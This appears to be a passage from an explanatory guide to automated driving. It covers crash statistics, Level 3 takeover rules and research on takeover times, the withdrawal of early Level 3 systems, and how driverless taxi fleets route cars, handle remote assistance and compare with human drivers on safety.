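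Crash rates per kilometre can also mislead, because people use assistance more on easier roads. Suppose that every driver, assisted or not, has one crash per million kilometres on motorways and four in town. If 90 per cent of assisted driving takes place on motorways, assisted drivers average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 crashes per million kilometres. If only 30 per cent of manual driving takes place there, manual drivers average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. Assistance then looks more than twice as safe, although it makes no difference on either kind of road. Differences in the age of the cars and their drivers can distort the comparison in the same way.

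Investigators also have to establish who was driving. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). In July, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in a fatal Tesla crash had overridden Full Self-Driving (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Whether such a crash is classed as manual or assisted depends on whether the count considers only the moment of impact or also includes the preceding seconds.

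A fairer method compares similar cars with and without the feature. In 2024 the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, did this with Nissan and BMW models. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that features such as automatic emergency braking already prevent. The systems were older and did not handle turns or junctions, so the result may not hold for point-to-point assistance.

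RDW similarly compared data from recent Teslas without the company's newer system with data from test cars that had driven in Europe with it. RDW also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. It reported that by June 2026, nearly 40,000 equipped cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

That is about 600 km per car. RDW does not define a relevant incident, or say how much of the distance the cars drove with the system on. Even if the system was on the whole time, 24 million km is too little to judge the risk of death. If ordinary drivers had one fatal crash every 200 million km, both they and a system twice as dangerous would most likely have none in 24 million km. The distance is more useful for judging the risk of less severe incidents. With none in 24 million km, a true rate above one in 8 million km is unlikely.

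ETSC argues that no public evidence shows a safety benefit from the system. RDW replies that manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, which it cannot always publish. RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, so it will learn of problems sooner. Outside researchers, however, still cannot check the comparison the approval is based on.

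## A car that drives itself until it asks the person to take over

At Level 3, the supervising driver becomes a fallback-ready user, who may look away from the road until the system issues a request to intervene. Carmakers often call this "eyes-off" driving. The user no longer has to watch for rare mistakes, but may have to stop watching a film and take over driving on a motorway within seconds.

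### From activation to takeover

Suppose the car on the airport trip has a Level 3 motorway feature. The trip then goes like this:

1. The driver takes the car from home to motorway A herself. When the conditions are right, the dashboard offers the feature and she switches it on.
2. The system steers, controls the speed, watches the road and responds to other traffic.
3. She looks away and reads.
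4. The system reaches a limit, such as the airport exit or heavy rain, or detects a fault.
5. It issues a request to intervene and keeps driving in the meantime.
6. She takes the wheel. If she does not, the car slows down and stops.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for each of these steps in what it calls automated lane keeping systems. United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it. The original version, which took effect in January 2021, allowed such systems only up to 60 km/h. From 4 January 2023, an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

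The system may switch on only if the driver deliberately activates it, wears a seat belt and is available to take over. It must also pass a check of its sensors. The road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which rules out town road B and country lane C.

While the driver reads, the car has to check that she could respond. It looks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If it doesn't find them, it warns her, and within another 15 seconds it issues a request to intervene. It also issues one if she unbuckles her belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. A Level 3 driver may therefore watch a film but may not sleep or climb into the back.

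### When nobody responds

If the driver takes the wheel and continues to the airport, or steers a damaged car onto the shoulder, she is performing the fallback. J3016 uses a separate term, failure mitigation strategy, for an automatic stop after the person has failed to respond or after a fault too severe for the system to keep driving. Such a stop may leave the car in its lane, which is better than letting it continue with nobody driving. But a stationary car in a motorway lane is also dangerous, as was the case with the Honda in the San Antonio crash.

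A Level 3 car can have a good automatic stop and still be at Level 3, because its design relies on the person to respond first. J3016 does not require a Level 3 car to have a failure mitigation strategy, but the UN regulation does require an automatic stop, called a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car must choose the stopping place, such as the hard shoulder, that reduces the risk most in the circumstances. Systems approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. For these systems, the regulation requires part of what J3016 requires only at Level 4.

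### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres a second. The table describes a car that keeps this speed after a request to intervene while the driver does nothing.

| Time after the request | Distance covered | What happens under the regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | The car gives a visual signal together with a sound or vibration, and films and games on its own screens stop |
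| 4 seconds at the latest | 144 metres | The warning becomes stronger and includes one the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | 361 metres | The automatic stop begins |
| About 19 seconds | 524 metres | The car is stationary, if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared |

The car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins the automatic stop, and a manufacturer may give the driver longer. If a severe failure occurs, the car may begin the stop at once.

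The airport exit is a planned event because it can be known in advance. The car must ask the driver to take over early enough to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. In this example, that means at least 524 metres before the exit, and earlier if the car brakes more gently.

Unexpected obstacles leave less time. In the roadworks example, the cones came into view 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 108 km/h. The car would reach them in five seconds, so a request that gives the driver ten seconds to take over would not solve the problem. The system has to deal with the cones itself, and the regulation requires it to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed it operates at. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would take all 150 metres to stop the car, so it should brake harder.

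Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, told Reuters that the hard part of Level 3 is building a system that can detect when it needs a person, warn them and keep driving until they take over. He puts the time until the person takes over at six seconds or more, and "probably much more" (TimesLIVE, *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow*, 2026).

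### How quickly people take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. In a typical experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator reads or plays a game until the car issues a request or an obstacle appears. The takeover time runs from that moment until the person brakes, steers or presses a button. Several research groups count a takeover once the person has turned the wheel 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down.

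The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which nobody needed to hurry. People with more time tend to use it, for instance to check the mirrors or adjust the seat, so a long takeover time is not necessarily bad.

The next table gives average differences between conditions that researchers compared within the same experiments.

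| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Other traffic around the car | 0.49 seconds longer |
| Looking at something without holding it | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second shorter |
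| Request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds shorter |

At 130 km/h, a car travels 48 metres in the extra time a driver using a handheld device needs to take over. The regulation requires entertainment on the car's own screens to shut off when a takeover request begins, but it does not cover a phone in the driver's hand. Zhang and colleagues recommend against using handheld devices where urgent takeovers are possible and suggest a mounted display as a safer option.

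The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound are each based on five or fewer studies. Closing one's eyes for an experiment is different from being drowsy after an hour on the motorway, and most of the studies did not record how sleepy people were. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow response puts nobody in danger. The direction of an effect probably carries over to real roads better than its size in seconds.

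Averages also hide the drivers who matter most for safety, those who respond slowly or not at all. Published averages exclude participants who never reacted, so people look quicker than they are. Individual times also varied more where the average was longer (r = 0.82). As an invented example, suppose a million drivers each receive one request a week, and one response in 1,000 takes more than ten seconds. Then 1,000 cars a week could begin an automatic stop, even if the average driver takes over in three seconds. Designers therefore have to plan for the slowest responses.

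General Motors (GM), which plans an eyes-off system for 2028, is studying how people take over from the car, using hundreds of volunteers in a simulator. Associated Press' *From ‘Hands-Free’ to ‘Eyes-Off’* (2026) describes how the researchers let people play the phone game Candy Crush and then interrupt them. They record eye movements, heart rate and the number of seconds a person needs to take full control. They also look for unnecessary takeovers, since a driver who grabs the wheel while the system is working well may create a new danger.

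### Why a quick grab of the wheel is not enough

If rain triggers a takeover request on motorway A, the driver may have her hands on the wheel after 2.7 seconds but still may not know that the lorry ahead is braking or that a motorcycle is beside her. To drive safely, she needs to know where the other vehicles are, how fast they are moving and why the system can no longer drive.

Zhang and colleagues summarise some early reviews that looked at the quality of takeovers as well as their speed. One concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, and another considered ten seconds adequate. People given more time took over later but drove better afterwards. Under time pressure or a heavy mental load, some responded quickly but braked or steered so sharply that it was dangerous.

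Recovery can also continue long after the takeover. In a simulator experiment by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers needed roughly 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. If drivers on real roads need as long, a car that gives its driver ten seconds to take over may hand back control well before she can drive normally.

The UN rules are meant to prevent takeovers by drivers who are plainly not paying attention. While the car is requesting a takeover, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because she is looking at the road or the mirrors. She can also override the system by steering firmly enough. The attention check helps when somebody grabs the wheel while still reading, but a person can look at the road briefly without understanding what is happening there.

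Once the system is off, the car is not allowed to switch automatically to lane centring or adaptive cruise control. It may gradually reduce some steering support so the driver can get used to the wheel, and emergency braking stays on. Apart from that, the driver goes straight from Level 3 to Level 0. This gives the driver more to do at a difficult moment, but leaves less doubt about who is steering.

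### The driving practice that people lose

Level 3 also gives drivers less practice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of automated plants take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual, but automation has left them with less practice. A Level 3 driver may similarly spend months reading on dry, clear motorways and then have to drive in the first heavy rain of autumn.

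This loss may not be obvious from the total number of hours a person drives. Suppose she drives 300 hours a year, 100 of them on motorways, and the system then drives 90 of those motorway hours. She still drives for 210 hours, but only 10 of them are on motorways, where she will have to respond to requests to take over.

There is little direct evidence on whether drivers lose their skills, because few people have owned Level 3 cars and none for very long. Airline pilots offer a partial comparison. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to handle the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If driving is similar, people may remember how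 to steer and brake but become worse at anticipating what traffic will do. However, pilots have far more training than drivers and are tested regularly.

Practicing takeovers seems to help, since people in the experiments responded one second faster on their second takeover. But a better system issues fewer requests, so its users get less practice. Short training sessions could make up for some of this, as could regular trips with the feature switched off. A person who learns to drive in an eyes-off car might need both even more, because she would have no earlier experience of manual driving.

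### Routes that keep the automation running

The limits of a Level 3 feature can also affect the choice of route. With time valued at 0.30 euro a minute, lane C had the lowest total cost to the airport, equivalent to 30 minutes against 35 for motorway A. That calculation values every minute in the car equally, but the system could drive for 20 of the 25 minutes on motorway A while the person works, so she may mind those minutes less.

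A route planner could allow for this by counting each eyes-off minute as a fraction of an ordinary one:

cost in minutes = minutes the person drives + fraction × eyes-off minutes + toll ÷ value of one minute

If an eyes-off minute counts as half, motorway A comes to 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 minutes and becomes the best choice. Lane C stays at 30 because the feature does not work there. The two routes are equal when an eyes-off minute counts as three quarters. The driver pays the toll to get 20 minutes for her own use, although the trip is only five minutes faster.

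The comparison depends on the feature being available. If heavy rain prevents its use, A counts as 35 minutes again, and the driver may learn this only after she has joined the motorway. The planner would need a weather forecast and up-to-date information about roadworks. It should also count interruptions, because 20 uninterrupted minutes are more useful to someone writing a report than five four-minute periods that each end in a takeover.

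Companies have patented route planners that take account of where automated driving is possible. A patent is not evidence that any car on sale uses such a planner or that the planner works well.

This kind of route is only a suggestion, and the driver may still take town road B to see her friend. But drivers may accept a default route to avoid having to drive. A carmaker that sells eyes-off driving by subscription also has a commercial reason to favour roads where the feature works. The screen should therefore show that A costs 3 euros and why the software recommends it.

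Whether the driver has entered a destination also affects the takeover. If she has entered the airport, the system can announce the exit well ahead, and people in the experiments took over about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request. Without a destination, a lane-keeping system stays on the motorway, so the driver has to remember the exit herself. Under the UN rules, switching on the indicator then triggers a request to intervene.

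### Why the first Level 3 cars lost their customers

Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot was the first certified Level 3 system in Japan, according to ArcaMax. Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot in Germany and the United States, and BMW with Personal Pilot L3 in Germany. When first sold, the German systems worked only up to 60 km/h. Mercedes-Benz later raised its German limit to 95 km/h.

The American version of Drive Pilot had even narrower limits. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* reports that it worked only in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), on certain highway sections in California and Nevada. Drivers bought the hardware with the car and then paid 2,500 dollars a year.

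That price makes sense only for someone who spends a lot of time in traffic jams where the system works. A commuter who can use it for 20 minutes on each of 250 working days gets about 83 hours a year, at 30 dollars an hour. With five usable minutes a day, the price is 120 dollars an hour. The American system would not switch on during the airport trip, because the motorway traffic flows at 108 km/h.

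In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class. BMW then left its system, a 6,000-euro option, out of the new 7 Series, citing limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Stellantis had shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025, before putting the system on sale.

S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) concludes that early Level 3 systems worked technically but could not earn back their cost. According to a McKinsey survey reported by TimesLIVE, developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to 1.5 billion dollars, about twice as much as a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. Carmakers could therefore offer supervised driving on nearly the whole trip for less money than eyes-off driving in a traffic jam. They also worried about liability while the system drives.

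Legal restrictions narrowed the market further. An approval under the UN regulation covers the car, but each country decides whether people may use the system on its roads. By April 2026, only a few countries allowed it, including Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, according to S&P Global. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz found state-by-state certification in the United States complex.

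The withdrawals are strong evidence against Level 3 systems that work only at low speeds on a few roads. They are weaker evidence against a system that works at 130 km/h (81 mph), because no carmaker has yet tested the demand for one. Mercedes-Benz is developing a later version for speeds up to that limit. According to WardsAuto, this mainly requires backup systems for steering, braking and power. The car has to remain steerable after a component fails because nobody is watching the road.

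### China's pilot and the plans for 2028

China began approving Level 3 cars while the German carmakers were withdrawing. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry approved two electric saloons with Level 3 systems, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* gives the limits as 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing and 50 km/h in jams in Chongqing. The cars have ordinary legal status, with official number plates instead of test permits. They stay in a single lane, and drivers may not close their eyes for long or undo their seat belts.

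BYD, Nio and SAIC are also in the pilot programme, according to China Daily's *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (2026). *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen received a permit to test a Level 3 car in Hefei and hopes to begin deliveries in 2027. In October 2026 the Associated Press wrote that no passenger car in production had eyes-off technology. That claim seems too broad given the Chinese approvals, although those cars may use the technology only on pilot roads.

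In the United States, GM and Ford aim to offer eyes-off driving in 2028, and Honda has also announced plans for it. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told the Associated Press that a group of companies is working towards 2028. Their systems are meant to run at motorway speeds and on many more roads than the first generation. The companies expect people to pay for the time this frees. On the airport trip, such a system would free 20 minutes of ordinary motorway driving, while a first-generation system would free none.

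GM will first offer eyes-off driving in the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV. According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, the test vehicles have cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and backup steering, braking and power. Early reports described a system for about 600,000 miles of mapped roads that would still need a person at motorway exits. GM has not announced a price, and only a few states permit eyes-off driving.

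GM cites more than 700 million miles driven with Super Cruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, with no reported crashes attributed to it. That record is weak evidence that eyes-off driving is safe, because these drivers, unlike eyes-off drivers, were supervising the car the whole time and could correct its mistakes.

Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, denies that the company is building a Level 3 system. Walford reports that Anderson sees a gap between systems that need a ready human and systems that don't, and wants to go straight to a car that is safe without continuous supervision. But a Level 3 car doesn't need continuous supervision either. GM's feature is at Level 4 on the motorway if the car is designed to reach a minimal risk condition without any help, even if a person has to drive from the exit to the airport, but it is at Level 3 if safety depends on the driver putting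 down her phone and taking over in time.

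## A car that plans and drives the whole trip

In a driverless taxi, the passenger enters a destination, and software chooses the route and drives the car there. Almost all such cars belong to fleets, so the passenger shares the strategic decisions with a company that has other cars and customers to consider. These cars are at Level 4, which means they need no fallback-ready user but drive only within their operational design domain. Level 5 cars do not exist yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

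### From request to drop-off

The table shows a typical division of work on a trip to the airport. Details differ between operators, and some of the car's planning may run on a distant server.

| Stage | Passenger | Fleet operator | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Enters the destination and any stops | Sets the service area and the fare | Reports its position and battery charge |
| Assignment | Accepts or cancels | Chooses the car | Drives to the pick-up |
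| Pick-up | Proposes a place | Rules out unsuitable places | Finds a free space nearby |
| Route | Influences it only through stops | Decides which roads the fleet may use and what counts as a cost | Follows the route with the lowest cost |
| Driving | Does nothing | Decides in which weather the fleet runs | Performs the whole dynamic driving task |
| Rerouting | May change the destination | Closes roads to the fleet | Continues on the new route from where it is |
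| Obstruction | May call customer support | Provides remote assistance | Waits, or carries on with the advice |
| Arrival | May move the drop-off point | Rules out unsuitable places | Chooses where exactly to stop |

The operator sometimes sends a car that is not the nearest, to reduce the total time customers wait. Suppose car 1 is 3 minutes from the passenger and 4 from another customer, while car 2 is 5 minutes from her and 12 from him. If she gets car 1, the two customers wait 3 + 12 = 15 minutes. If she gets car 2, they wait 5 + 4 = 9. She waits two minutes longer so that he waits eight minutes less, the same kind of trade as on the ring road and the bridge road.

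The pick-up point is also a compromise. A taxi driver can stop in front of a gate for ten seconds, but an operator of driverless cars has to decide in advance where they may stop, so the passenger may have to walk to the corner with her suitcase.

Once she is in, the car repeats the same loop of sensing, predicting and planning that the supervised car used to get past the bus, but nobody is watching for its mistakes.

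### What a fleet counts as the cost of a route

Before searching for a route, a fleet operator removes the roads its cars cannot use. Lane C has no painted markings, so we assume it is outside the operational design domain and is removed. Operators also need detailed maps. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, starts in a new city by having human drivers map the streets, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

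The set of usable roads can shrink suddenly. In 2026, Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months and began gradually bringing them back at the end of July (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). During such a pause, a car taking a passenger to the airport could use only town road B.

When A and B are both open, the operator can assign each a cost that includes more than the passenger's time. The figures below are invented and assume a fixed fare, so the operator pays the toll.

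| Cost in euros | Motorway A, 25 minutes | Town road B, 32 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's time at 0.30 a minute | 7.50 | 9.60 |
| Toll | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| Electricity | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Expected cost of crashes | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Subtotal | 13.00 | 11.60 |
| Car's time on a quiet morning, 0.10 a minute | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| Total on a quiet morning | 15.50 | 14.80 |
| Car's time in the rush hour, 0.50 a minute | 12.50 | 16.00 |
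| Total in the rush hour | 25.50 | 27.60 |

The car's time is worth what it could earn from the next customer. On a quiet morning nobody else is waiting, so the operator saves the toll and sends the passenger through town. In the rush hour the operator pays the toll to get the car back seven minutes sooner. The two roads cost the operator the same when a minute of the car's time is worth 0.20 euro. The passenger values her time the same in both cases, and she may never learn why Monday's trip took a different road from Sunday's.

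If taking the motorway would leave the battery too low for another trip, the operator can choose the town road, send a car with more charge, or plan a charging stop near the airport after the drop-off. Unlike a private driver, who plans for one battery and one trip, the operator also has to stagger charging across the fleet so that enough cars are free when demand peaks.

A fleet also has to route empty cars. Hubbard's figures, from filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, show that 47.9 per cent of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a rider, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Some of these cars were on their way to a customer, but the miles with no ride assigned rose by half in one quarter. The filings don't show why, but Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing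 for new areas, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed.

### The airport trip with the friend on board

The passenger books a trip to the airport during rush hour, and the operator selects motorway A. Three minutes after the car leaves home, a friend messages to ask for a lift. The passenger adds the friend's house as a stop, and the planner looks for a new route from the car's current position.

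If no side road connects the two routes, the car has to go back. That takes 3 minutes, followed by 12 to the friend's house, 2 for loading a suitcase and 20 to the airport. With the 3 minutes already driven, the trip takes 40 minutes. It would have taken 34 if she had entered the stop before leaving. If the message had come a few minutes later, the car would have been on the motorway and unable to turn around until the next exit.

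Adding a stop is also the passenger's main way to influence the route. She can't tell the car to take town road B just because she likes it, but the car has to go that way if she enters an address on it. If the friend lived on lane C, however, the app would have to refuse the stop or propose a meeting place on a road the fleet can use.

### What the passenger can change, and what she cannot

Waymo's riders can change the destination or add a stop in the app during the ride. They can also press a button in the app or on the passenger screen to ask the car to pull over, and they can call a support agent. They can't choose between routes to the same place. When Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in late 2025, riders could use the app to register interest in freeway trips, but Waymo's software still decided which trips used a freeway. Riders aren't allowed in the driver's seat, although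 the car still has a steering wheel.

Tesla's first robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, also had a button for pulling over. Its newer Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so a passenger could not drive it even in an emergency. But according to Tesla's guide for emergency services, described in UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*, rescuers can move the car from its touchscreen once a camera on the door pillar has verified their identification.

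These arrangements fit section 8.9 of J3016, which covers requests to drive or stop while an automated driving system is on. At Level 3, SAE International expects the system to hand over control when the fallback-ready user asks, because the user may have noticed a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken steering part. Passengers in a vehicle built only for driverless operation may be able to demand a stop, for example with an emergency lever, and the system then brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. If a Level 4 or Level 5 car has driving controls, the system may delay the handover until it is safe.

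When a passenger demands a stop, the car should therefore find a safe place first. If she feels ill on motorway A and presses the button, the car should look for a shoulder or an exit, which can take several minutes. Stopping at once in a traffic lane would obey her more literally but put her in more danger.

### When the car cannot continue

If a tyre bursts on the motorway, a Level 4 car has to reach the shoulder by itself, and the operator sends another car. SAE International illustrates Level 4 with a car that loses all power and still reaches a minimal risk condition. In practice, this requires a second power source for the brakes and steering.

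Pulling over is not always the safest response. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began an ordinary fallback manoeuvre and tried to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres, which made her injuries worse. Cruise halted its driverless operations that month.

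Many problems are less serious than a fault. For example, a working car may be unable to determine whether it may cross a solid line to get round a removal van, so it stops and requests remote assistance. A remote employee looks through the car's cameras and confirms that the van is parked, or proposes a path. The car still does all the steering and braking, and it should reject advice that would lead to a collision.

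In remote driving, by contrast, a distant person, whom J3016 calls a remote driver, steers and brakes in real time. The difference matters most when the connection is poor. If sending pictures and commands takes 0.3 seconds in total, a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres during that delay, on top of the distance it covers while the remote driver reacts. If the connection fails, nobody is driving, whereas a car that relies on remote assistance waits for an answer, which is usually less dangerous.

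Public records often don't distinguish remote operators from remote assistants. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found that the American federal crash database puts both in a single category, and they recommend separating them.

Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. That is about 4 stops per 100 rides, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a 20-mile trip to the airport would need help about one time in ten. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the assistants' work grows with the miles driven, including miles driven without passengers.

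### Safe driving and a failed trip

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stood still at junctions and held up traffic. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a remote assistant a request to confirm what their sensors detect, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

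This kind of problem does not show up in averages. The California total for the third quarter averages just over one request a minute, which a small team can handle. But if 300 cars ask within five minutes and the team can answer 20 a minute, clearing the queue takes 15 minutes, and the last car waits at its junction for at least 10. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they do not all wait for the same few people. A fleet operator needs to staff for the worst hour, or give its cars enough information about a power cut to proceed without asking.

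A trip can also fail for a passenger even when the car hits nothing and follows its own driving rules. Around the end of 2024, Mike Johns was on his way to catch a flight at an airport in Arizona when his Waymo began to circle a car park. He filmed it while he spoke to a support agent, who could not steer the car for him. Waymo put the delay at about five minutes and did not charge him.

Driverless cars sometimes hold up other people. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, an unofficial copy of an article from The Verge, describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It adds that such incidents rarely appear in the data operators must report to the federal government, because those reports concern crashes. Hubbard found that complaints about Waymo in California rose in a quarter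 when collisions fell from 291 to 201. A fair assessment would therefore also need figures such as the share of trips that end more than ten minutes late and the number of minutes that stopped cars block a lane.

### How often driverless cars crash

Waymo's own comparison is the largest. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas. According to El Español, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. The biggest difference was at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. These counts include crashes that were other drivers' fault.

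The figure for human drivers is an estimate. Waymo starts with police reports from the same counties and leaves out freeways. It then adjusts for unreported injury crashes. The federal regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, so this adjustment raises the police count by almost half. Waymo also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

The study by Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS is more independent, though it has not yet passed peer review and takes its mileage figures from Waymo. It covers 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers report only some of their crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes, involving several companies, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called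 the police. They decided that such a person would or might have done so in 22 per cent of the crashes. Waymo's driverless cars were involved in 64 of these.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| With nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Side impact or angled | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
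| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Running into the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

A value of 0.32 means 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. This is the case for pedestrians and cyclists, so the study doesn't show that the cars are safer for them. Waymo's larger count suggests that they are. By March 2026 it included 6 pedestrian injury crashes, where Waymo expected 81, and 9 cyclist crashes, where Waymo expected 56.

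Shares of crashes can be misleading. Waymo's rate of side impacts and angled crashes is 61 per cent lower than the human rate, even though these crashes make up 36 per cent of Waymo's total and only 29 per cent of the human total. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that a type of crash shrinks as a share only if its rate falls by a larger percentage than the overall crash rate.

The estimated safety benefit depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 7.25 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise their figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards busy parts of the city, while the IIHS researchers used the whole urban area. The two methods also give different counts of Waymo's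 own crashes. Waymo's method shows a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes, and the IIHS method shows 76 per cent. Both reductions are large, so the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers looks secure, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another objection, that new cars full of sensors are compared with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with people driving the latest generation of cars. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 86 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 90 per cent fewer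 injury claims, though the comparison group still included drunk and distracted people. Teoh and colleagues accept that an average driver and a careful one are both legitimate standards, but their study tests only the first.

Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 of 64, had nobody inside, which lowers the injury count because fewer people could be hurt. As with Tesla's Dutch figures, the distance is too short to compare deaths, since human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Even with 271 million miles, Waymo does not yet have enough data to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

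Both comparisons leave out freeways, so for the airport passenger the evidence applies more to town road B than to motorway A. It also applies only to Waymo, because other operators do not publish the miles they drive. IIHS president David Harkey considers the current reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### Where driverless cars run, and who can own one

Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed within weeks. Waymo has more than 4,000 cars, according to Clubic, and gives over 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae. In October it added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) of coverage across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250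 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Chinese companies, including Baidu, also run driverless taxis.

Private owners have access to far less automation. In 2022 German authorities approved a Level 4 parking system from Bosch and Mercedes-Benz for one garage at Stuttgart airport. The driver gets out at the entrance and the car parks itself, so the system automates only the last few hundred metres of the trip.

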